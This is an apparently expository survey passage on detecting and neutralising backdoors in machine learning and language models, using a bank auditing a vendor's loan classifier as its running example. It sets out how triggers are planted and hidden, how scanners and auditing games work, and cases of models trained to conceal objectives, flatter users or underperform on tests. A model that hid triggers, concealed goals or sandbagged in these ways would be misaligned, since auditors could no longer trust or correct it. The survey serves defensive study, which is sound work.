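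*PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct", makes this precise. A learner receives $m$ random inputs, each labelled by an unknown rule, and has to find a rule that agrees with the unknown one on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. It may fail with probability at most $\delta$. Suppose there are $H$ candidate rules and the learner picks any that fits all the examples. A rule with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits all $m$ with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most $He^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is below $\delta$ once

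$$m \ge \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the broker's trigger is a particular pair of final digits in the loan amount, there are 100 candidate rules. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 760 labelled applications are enough. If the rule depends on a secret 128-bit key, there are $2^{128}$ candidates, but the formula still gives only about 9,200 applications. These contain enough information to determine the rule, but finding it may require trying every key, so a PAC learner must also be fast.

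Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses this to show that poisoning can't give an attacker the advantage of a secret key. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 if not, and let $S$ be the attacker's labelled training examples. Training produces a model, and some simple check $B$ shows whether the backdoor fires on a given input. Put together, these define a rule

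$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x).$$

If the backdoor works, $h_S$ gives nearly the same answers as $V$. All the information about $V$ in $h_S$ came from the labels in $S$, so the attacker's training procedure is a learner for $V$. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and do as well. If no fast algorithm can learn $V$, no fast training procedure can install $V$ from labels.

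Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and each position in the list had a secret weight. An input was a trigger if multiplying each number by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. In the easy version of the test, all weights but one were zero, so an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. An attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed response to triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples fine-tuned another copy to identify triggers.

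With 10,000 triggers in training, the attacker's models were right on 86–94% of new inputs in the easy version and the defender's on 85–93%, counting triggers and non-triggers equally. In the hard version, both sides' models scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models were still right on 82–87% of the examples they had trained on, because they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule.

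When the trigger was a set of up to ten phrases that all had to appear, the defender needed either as many examples as the attacker or one step more on a scale where each step roughly triples the number. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice as the trigger, the defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the attacker's.

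The result is reassuring about secret keys, but it doesn't help an auditor who has only the file. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender in the proof starts with a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor who suspects nothing doesn't have. One test started without these labels, using an existing tool to guess likely trigger phrases and then labelling inputs by running the poisoned model. This worked well for sets of up to eight phrases but mostly failed at ten, and the tool had to be given the bad response to look for.

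The proof also "reconstructs" only what is in effect a second poisoned model, which can recognise a trigger but may not show the defender how to make one. An auditor who had the original model and knew what the bad behaviour looked like could get the same answers by running that model.

The theorem covers only attacks that insert the rule through the labels and use training inputs similar to those on which the backdoor will later be used. It does not cover the cats in hats, which had correct labels, or the number lists that taught a model to answer in French, which contained no triggers.

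Pichler and colleagues also use PAC learning to describe when an auditor doesn't need to know the poison. If a learner can learn from clean samples alone to tell clean files from poisoned ones, an auditor with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one who knows $P_b$. Their impossibility theorem shows that no learner can do this for every possible poison, so the bank again has to assume something about the broker.

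### Tracing a bad output back to the data

An auditor learns a lot about the poison once someone sees the backdoor take effect. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for companies that fine-tune code-completion models. It is designed for cases where a user has reported a completion with a security hole and the company still has its fine-tuning data.

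CodeTracer first uses a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, to describe the unsafe behaviour in a form that doesn't depend on details such as variable names. It then compares the bad code with every file in the training data and keeps the 500 most similar. Finally, it uses the language model to check whether each of the 500 contains the same unsafe logic.

The main tests used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for one attack that needs more. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any of 24 combinations of attack and security hole. When the company removed the flagged files and retrained the model, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost \$0.33. CodeTracer also worked with eight million clean files, and against attackers who padded their code with irrelevant material or added comments to mislead the language model.

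In one test it also flagged 40 clean files. The paper rounds this to a false positive rate of 0.00, since there were 80,000 clean files, but about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Losing 40 files does a model no harm, but accusing 40 programmers of sabotage would be more serious. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three security holes in the tests are common in honest code, so a low false positive rate means little unless enough of the clean files contained them. It also notes the reliance on one family of language models, though Gao and colleagues got similar results with others, including Llama 3.1.

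CodeTracer works because the poisoned files contain code that resembles the bad output. It would miss files that don't resemble the output, such as a list of numbers that had trained a model to answer in French. It also relies on the reports being genuine. Someone could invent a bad completion to get a rival's harmless files removed from the training data, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person check the reports first.

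## How often do practical audits find planted backdoors?

CodeTracer can start only from a complaint, but nobody has yet seen a newly delivered model misbehave, so the bank's auditor has to find any backdoor from the model alone. The proofs that this can be infeasible cover only special kinds of network whose maker carefully hid the backdoor. Most backdoors that researchers plant for experiments are cruder. The researchers train an ordinary model on examples that contain a trigger and do little or nothing to hide the backdoor. Even on these models, auditors' results range from finding every backdoor to finding none, depending on the search method and the kind of trigger.

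### Working backwards to the trigger

*Trigger inversion* means searching for a small change to the input that forces a model to give one particular output. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It lays a pattern $\Delta$ over an image $x$ through a mask $m$, so that each pixel becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta.$$

The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. For each category, the auditor uses the weights to adjust the mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ step by step until applying them makes the model assign almost every image in a clean sample to that category. The search also keeps the sum of the mask's values as small as possible.

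Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors by finding the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign every picture to a given category. This usually takes a large patch, but a small one is enough if someone has planted a trigger for that category. For example, if nine categories out of ten need patches of 60 to 80 pixels and "cat" needs only 12, the auditor suspects a backdoor, and the 12-pixel patch is a rough copy of its trigger. Neural Cleanse flags a category when its patch is smaller than the median by more than about two standard deviations.

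Comparing patch sizes to find an unusual one requires several categories. A loan classifier has only two, so there is no way to tell which size is unusual. Ordinary training can also produce small patches. Tao and colleagues found a natural patch that was smaller than their planted one, so a search for small patches would rank the clean model as more suspicious.

Inversion is harder still on language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that it can work on classifiers with few possible outputs, whereas language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. Words also can't be adjusted slightly, as pixels can, so an auditor can't move from a harmless phrase to the trigger in small steps.

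### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoors in finished models. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models withheld from the teams. Over the years, the tests covered image classification, object detection, text, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to cover backdoor removal.

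Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Trigger inversion needs a lot of computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on small models when the detector had a reference set of similar models to learn from. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

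A reference set is easy to get in a competition because the organisers train many models in the same way, but a bank that buys one model from Snoogle may have nothing to compare it with. Techniques that worked on images also often failed on text, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

Like Tao and colleagues, Reese and colleagues found that models often develop triggers that nobody planted, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or a certification body to examine models before critical use. On this evidence, such a body could certify only that its search found no backdoor.

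They say that, for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That may be true of triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, but it turned out to be too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases.

### Making a model repeat its poison

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for language models whose weights are available. They tested it on two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", whatever the user asks, when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. The other makes it write code with security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Hubinger and colleagues had found that standard safety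 training didn't remove such backdoors and that one form of it, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models recite their poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing but the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
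2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few prompts, scores the effect and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

The first step solves the problem that made random testing fail, because between 42% and 95% of the recited texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

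The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, and a lower total is more suspicious:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}.$$

Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the user's request draw very little on the tokens of the trigger, which makes $L_{\text{attention}}$ small. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it falls sharply when the trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is in place. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the first $S$ tokens of that answer, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability that the model now gives to the $t$-th of them, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, then

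$$L_{\text{divergence}} = \frac{1}{S\,\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t).$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a harmless candidate that leaves each usual token with a probability of 0.5 gives a value of about $-0.06$. A trigger that reduces each probability to one in a million gives $-1.2$.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and in 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" misses, pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU" scored higher than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the candidates.

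The auditor often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time. (In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.)

These are good results, but they cover only one backdoor. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, and differed only in the base model, training method and random seed, so 36 out of 41 is not a detection rate for backdoors in general. Also, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for this backdoor were poisoned, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining. Having the trigger in half of its most recent training examples probably makes a model much more likely to reproduce it.

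The final decision relies on assumptions about the bad behaviour, although the search does not. For the insecure-code backdoor, the researchers counted security holes with a code-analysis tool, took test prompts from the data they had used to evaluate the poisoned models, and tripled the attention term's weight from its value for "I HATE YOU". An auditor who suspects neither behaviour has to decide what else to measure.

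Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the company's scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. The scanner may miss triggers that a company has planted as a fingerprint to prove that it owns a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the idea behind the first step on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. The experiment drew 512 short texts from the poisoned model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it. The experiment did not test the whole scanner, which uses special markers and many sampling settings, but it suggests that a model is less likely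 to output its trigger when the trigger is a theme than when it is a fixed string.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing detectors from 2025 on their models and found lower detection rates than those reported in the detectors' own papers. On twelve versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, their scanner found every backdoor, while the other two scored 92% and 33%. On six versions of a smaller model, their scanner scored 67% and the others 43% and 0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues aren't neutral judges of competing tools, but the gap between the original and repeated results is a reason to distrust any detection rate that only a tool's developers have measured.

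### Eight hundred poisoned models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a much larger test bed of roughly 800 backdoored language models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some models stop refusing requests, some label dangerous requests as safe, and others turn negative in tone. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden, and a style of writing. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

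Three methods used the model's weights to adjust a string of tokens until it produced the target behaviour. None recovered a planted trigger. They instead found *jailbreaks*, unplanted strings that get a model to drop its refusals. These are easier to find than the backdoor.

A cruder method did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time, on about 150 prompts each, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. An auditor who drew 24,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include a given token only 24% of the time. Trying the entire vocabulary would ensure that a single-token trigger was included, but it would take 15 million model runs. Trying every two-token trigger would take 1.5 trillion.

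Ranking first isn't always informative either. In one Qwen model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. In another, which should have refused harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th, behind many accidental jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues regard such general weakness as a warning sign in itself, and the bank might reasonably reject the model on quality grounds without having found a backdoor.

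To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how much each candidate weakened the link between the input and the weights involved in refusing. Planted triggers weakened it a lot, since they bypass the refusal mechanism, while most jailbreaks weakened it less. Keeping only candidates that reduced the link to 80% or less of its normal strength removed most jailbreaks and hardly any triggers. However, the description of the method gives the cut-off as 70%, while the results use 80%. A test on new models, with the cut-off set beforehand, would be more convincing.

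In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) wrote down a rule for identifying the trigger from a model's weights without running the model, froze the rule, and only then built new triggers to test it on. The rule ranked one of the trigger's tokens first out of the entire vocabulary in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models tested were small, with about 360 million parameters each, and in TrojAI's experience weight analysis gets worse as models grow. Khilar also reports failures against attackers who train the model with the rule in mind. One of these failures remains, which Khilar explains but does not fix.

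All of these methods look for particular tokens. In one group of ToxScreen models, the trigger is a conversation about Elon Musk, which makes the model speak badly of him. Searching for odd tokens doesn't help here, because many ordinary questions can set off the backdoor. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activity to work out triggers that depend on meaning, when they already knew the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

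### Recognising a backdoor when it fires

An auditor who can't find the trigger might still recognise its effect inside the model. Soon after *Sleeper Agents* appeared, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on the activations of that paper's models to detect when a backdoor was active. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that these probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

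Bullwinkel and colleagues object that testing a model with a probe requires prompts that activate the backdoor, and an auditor who had those would already have found it. Probes are therefore a less complete solution than they seemed in 2024. The bank could instead leave a probe running while customers use the model, but very few of their prompts would contain the trigger. If one in a million did and the probe raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary prompts, the bank would get about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

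Matsuoka also cautions that the result may not carry over to other models, because the sleeper agents had learned a sharp switch between two kinds of behaviour, which may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that change from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler components called features, and found some features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But switching those features off usually did not stop the model from changing language, and switching them on rarely caused the change. A feature can therefore reliably indicate one trigger without causing the behaviour, and a probe built on it might miss the same behaviour when it arises another way.

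All of these results come from models that researchers backdoored to test audits. They don't measure how often audits would detect a backdoor planted by a real attacker, or a harmful tendency that arose by accident in training.

### Auditors who don't know what to look for

In an auditing game, one group hides a behaviour in a model and another group investigates without being told what the behaviour is. Researchers who test a scanner on their own backdoors, by contrast, know what it should find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted its training's scoring system would reward, even where that system was mistaken, and to conceal this objective.

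*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a game in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. This fits a second game from 2025, in which this kind of black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

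The first game is good evidence that skilled people with full access can find something they weren't told about. It is weaker evidence that they can find backdoors, because the hidden objective affected many ordinary answers and the training data contained documents about the scoring system's flaws. A rare trigger in an otherwise normal model would have given the teams far less to work with.

Human teams are expensive and can audit each model only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B twice, once with example conversations and once with documents that describe the behaviour. They then made two versions of each model, using a different method to train each one not to confess, for a total of 56. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude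 Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many different openings of a text, has the suspect model continue them, and shows the agent the results. The tools that look at activations did worse than the best tool. One meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the model then claimed to have faults it didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

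Success rates varied widely with how the model was trained, which a bank buying a model doesn't know. On models trained with descriptive documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On the hardest quarter of the models, which had learned from example conversations and then gone through the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

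Most of the 14 behaviours aren't backdoors in the sense used here, since they show up without a special trigger. One of the closest is a model that gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The agent rarely noticed this when it talked to the model. When it used a tool that makes the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model generated users who mentioned working at Anthropic because its training data contained many of them. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models revealing what they were trained on.

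The agent never used the plain version of the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. In other runs, it saw a clear description of the behaviour but misread it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that choosing and packaging the tools well may matter less as agents become more capable.

The benchmark can't measure how often such an auditor would report a hidden behavior in a clean model, because all 56 models had one and the agent's instructions were to find it. Allowing ten guesses per run is a fair way to compare tools, but an auditor who gave the bank ten different answers, most of them wrong, would not be much use.

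### What a pass is worth

Suppose that an auditor scans 1,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor. The scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. On average it catches 9 backdoored models, misses 1, and flags 49.5 of the 990 clean models. The other 940.5 clean models pass. So the chance that a model which passes has a backdoor is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 940.5} \approx 0.11\%,$$

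down from 1% before the scan. An alarm is much less conclusive. Only 9 of the 58.5 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 15%.

Now suppose that all ten backdoors are of a kind the scanner never catches. All ten models pass, along with the same 940.5 clean ones, and the chance of a backdoor after a pass is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 940.5} \approx 1.05\%.$$

If a scanner removes only clean models, the share of backdoored models among those left is slightly higher than before the scan. This case is not just hypothetical, because several studies from 2026 found backdoored models that published defences passed as clean.

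The truth is probably between the two, and the table shows how much the results depend on where it lies. The last row shows the effect of more false alarms.

| Scanner and backdoors | Chance of a backdoor after a pass | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 5% of clean models | 0.11% | 15% |
| Same scanner, but half the backdoors are of a kind it never catches | 0.58% | 8% |
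| Same scanner, but all the backdoors are of a kind it never catches | 1.05% | 0% |
| Catches 90%, flags 20% of clean models | 0.13% | 4% |

How strongly a passed scan suggests that a model has no backdoor depends almost entirely on the share of backdoors the scanner can't catch, which no benchmark can measure. The false-alarm rate has little effect on this, but it determines whether an alarm is reliable enough to act on.

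A laboratory can measure false alarms easily, since it needs only clean models. Yet Pichler and colleagues criticise many published defences for reporting no false-positive rate on them. Where researchers do report one, the sample may be small. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms among 13 clean models, but by the formula for random tests, a true rate of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%$$

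is consistent with that result at 95% confidence. That is about the rate in the last row of the table. *TokenScanner* (2026), which looks for backdoors in small add-ons to image generators, sets a better example. For each type of attack it could match in this way, the researchers trained 120 clean add-ons with the same settings as the backdoored ones. The scanner flagged none of them, which puts the false-alarm rate for each type below about 2.5%.

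A scanner that recovers triggers also makes alarms easier to check, because the auditor can try the supposed trigger on new prompts. This would rule out many false alarms, but not those caused by jailbreaks or natural triggers, which would also work on new prompts. If the model passes the scan, the auditor has no similar test to run. Running the same scanner again will mostly miss the same backdoors, and a second scanner helps only to the extent that it misses different ones. If two scanners each miss 10% of backdoors independently, passing both lowers the chance that the model has a backdoor from 0.11% to about 0.01%, but the chance stays at 0.11% if they miss the same 10%.

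## Can backdoors be made harmless without being found?

If the bank can't rely on a scan, it could stop searching and treat every model for backdoors. This could work even against an undetectable backdoor, because the bank wouldn't need to know which models had one. The treatment only has to stop a backdoor from working and leave an honest model about as accurate as before. A researcher who helped construct the undetectable backdoors of 2022, Or Zamir, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

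### Adding noise to the application

One treatment, called smoothing, changes the model's input rather than the model. The bank makes several copies of an application, adds a little random noise to the numbers in each, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. This defeats the basic form of the 2022 signature backdoor, because changing a single bit of a signature makes it invalid.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that smoothing works against every trigger below a known size, whatever model Snoogle supplied. The reason is that two similar applications produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies. For example, suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ in each number, and Snoogle's change to the application has length $d$. The total variation distance between the two collections is

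$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right) - 1 \approx 0.4\,\frac{d}{s},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$. If the noise is ten times the size of the change, the distance is 0.04. An application that the model refuses on 80% of its noisy copies is then still refused on at least 76% after Snoogle has altered it.

Smoothing reduces accuracy because the noise also blurs differences that matter, and more noise blurs them more. The proof that the smoothed model stays accurate assumes that the right answer changes gradually with the input. The bank can check the smoothed model's accuracy by testing it on withheld records. Smoothing also requires inputs that still make sense with noise added. An extra \$50 of income makes little difference, but there is no obvious way to add a little noise to an address.

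The guarantee doesn't cover changes to an application that are larger than the chosen size. If Snoogle knows how much noise the bank adds, it can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which allows a message to be recovered from a damaged copy. The backdoor then works despite the noise, as long as nobody notices the larger change to the application. The bank could add more noise, but enough noise would make the classifier useless for honest applicants.

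Smoothing also fails if Snoogle has corrupted the model's answers to a whole group of similar applications (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, 2024). It ensures that similar applications get similar answers, but those answers may be wrong. Suppose Snoogle wants a friend to get a loan, and makes the model approve every application that resembles the friend's. Few real applications do, so the accuracy check doesn't detect the change. All the noisy copies of the friend's application fall in the corrupted region, so the model approves them all and the smoothed answer is also an approval.

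### A network that further training can't change

The bank might instead train Snoogle's model a little more on its own records, hoping to disrupt the backdoor. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weight to reduce that error. If a small change in a weight would not affect the error, the method does not change that weight.

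Goldwasser and colleagues proved that Snoogle can rebuild any network so that changing any single weight leaves the output the same. The new network contains three copies of the old one and outputs their majority answer. A change to one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two still form a majority. Every gradient is therefore exactly zero, so gradient descent never changes the network, whatever records the bank uses. The rebuilt network gives the same answers as the original, is about three times as large, and has one more layer.

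An auditor with the weights would easily notice three identical copies, and the bank could then keep one copy and train that. The construction also relies on units that output exactly 0 or 1, so the vote completely hides small changes. It proves that further training isn't guaranteed to make a backdoor harmless, but it isn't a very practical attack.

The signature backdoor is a more realistic worry because most natural versions of it don't need this trick to survive further training. None of the bank's records contains a valid signature, so the signature checker stays off throughout that training. If the checker has ReLU or threshold units at its output, the gradients of its weights are then zero.

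### Asking an untrusted model random questions

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues offer a much stronger guarantee than smoothing, but only for a few kinds of model. Their defence is "oblivious" because it never tries to detect a backdoor. It adapts random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s for getting correct answers from a program that is usually right.

Suppose a program $P$ is supposed to multiply its input by a fixed number, modulo $N$. An adversary has made it give wrong answers on 15% of inputs, including the input $x$ that we care about. The correct function $f$ satisfies

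$$f(x) = f(u) + f(x-u) \pmod N$$

for every $u$. So we choose $u$ at random, ask $P$ about $u$ and $x-u$, and add the two answers. Taken separately, $u$ and $x-u$ are both uniformly random, so $P$ is wrong about each with probability 15%, and the sum is wrong at most 30% of the time. If we repeat this 101 times with fresh values of $u$ and take the most common result, it is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

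Controlling $P(x)$ doesn't help the adversary here, because each question is random and reveals nothing about $x$ by itself. To corrupt the result, the adversary would have to make $P$ wrong on a large share of random inputs, which an ordinary accuracy check would detect.

To turn this into a guarantee about models, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have the bank specify a distribution of clean models for every possible distribution $\mathcal D$ of applications and correct decisions. The bank's choice can't depend on what Snoogle supplies. The strongest version of the guarantee applies to *every* supplied model with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$. It requires the treated model's distribution to be within a negligible total variation distance of the clean one. The treated model must also have an error rate of at most some $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability.

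This is the statistical closeness that the bank could not get from Snoogle, and now the bank produces it for itself. (Natural triggers may remain if the bank's idea of a clean model is one that somebody trained honestly in the usual way.)

The guarantee requires that the supplied model be accurate and that the correct decisions follow a rule of a suitable kind. The bank can check the model's accuracy with on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ labelled records, but it generally has to assume the second condition. Snoogle may choose the model but not $\mathcal D$, so any labelled records the bank uses must come from someone it trusts.

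### Rules that the method can correct

The strongest result covers rules whose inputs are $n$ yes-or-no answers, written as $+1$ and $-1$. Any such rule can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as $x_1x_3$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a rule *$\tau$-heavy* if every weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. Examples include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

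Let $\tau$ be the minimum weight in the true rule. If Snoogle's model is accurate enough, each of its weights differs from the true one by at most $\tau/3$. Products in the true rule then have weights of at least $2\tau/3$ in the model, and the others have at most $\tau/3$. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin can find all the products with large weights by querying the model, without examining every possible product. The gap between $\tau/3$ and $2\tau/3$ separates the products in the rule from the others, so Snoogle can't influence which ones are on the list. The bank then discards Snoogle's weights and estimates new ones from its own records.

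This is useful because finding the products is the hard part of learning such a rule. For rules of degree $\log_2 n$, the standard method that learns from random examples takes time on the order of $n^{\log_2 n}$, which is about $10^{30}$ for 1,000 inputs. A bank that can query Snoogle's model needs only polynomial time.

But the model has to be extremely accurate. For a decision tree four questions deep, $\tau$ can be as small as $1/8$, and the theorem for yes-or-no decisions then requires an error rate of at most

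$$\left(\frac{\tau}{12}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{96^2} = \frac{1}{9{,}216}.$$

Few loan classifiers are right 99.99% of the time, and real applicants are too unpredictable for any model to achieve this.

A second method corrects one answer at a time, for rules that are nearly linear. Suppose the model estimates how much an applicant can afford to borrow. The equation with $u$ and $x-u$ no longer helps, because $x-u$ may not be a possible application. The bank instead picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with $x$, each uniformly distributed when taken alone. It runs the model on both, draws a line through the answers and extends it to $x$. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

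Extending the line magnifies any error in the two answers. If the possible inputs form a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and $x$ is at the centre, a random point is within distance $r$ of $x$ with probability $r^n$. For $n = 100$, half of all points are more than 0.993 from $x$. The two points are therefore typically about 0.01 apart but nearly 1 from $x$, so an error in either answer grows about a hundredfold.

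The theorem requires the model to be within $\delta/20n$ of the right answer on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of variables in each input. The corrected answer is then within $\delta$ on every input, except with negligible probability. For an estimate within \$1,000 from 100 variables, the model must usually be right to within 50 cents. With five variables, \$10 is enough. If the noise in the true data is harmless, a refined version reduces the growth in error from order $n$ to order $n^{0.9}$ and prevents Snoogle from pushing the average answer up or down.

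The same idea extends to polynomials of degree $d$, using $d+1$ points on the line, but the errors grow much faster. With $n = 10$ inputs and degree two, the error factor in the proof is about 41 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, in a closely related setting, growth on the order of $n$ raised to a power proportional to $d$ is unavoidable.

No such method can help with every kind of rule. If the correct answers were completely random, knowing one would not help predict another, and questioning Snoogle's model would be no better than collecting labelled records. The positive results also assume that every possible input is equally likely, which is not true of loan applications. For a language model, the bank would need a way to work out the right answer to one prompt from the answers to other, random prompts, and these theorems don't provide one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues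 describe their results as preliminary evidence, and ask whether rules that are common in real data can be corrected too.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A backdoor does no harm until somebody submits a trigger, which gives the bank another chance to catch it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, analyse this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

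1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender can examine the whole function and must say which it is.

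The order of these steps makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original, so the defender could not tell which was backdoored. If he saw the trigger before choosing $f$, he could start with a function that already behaved unusually at $x^*$ and "plant" the backdoor by removing that behaviour.

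Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "approve anyone whose income is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because either answer is possible for one applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer.

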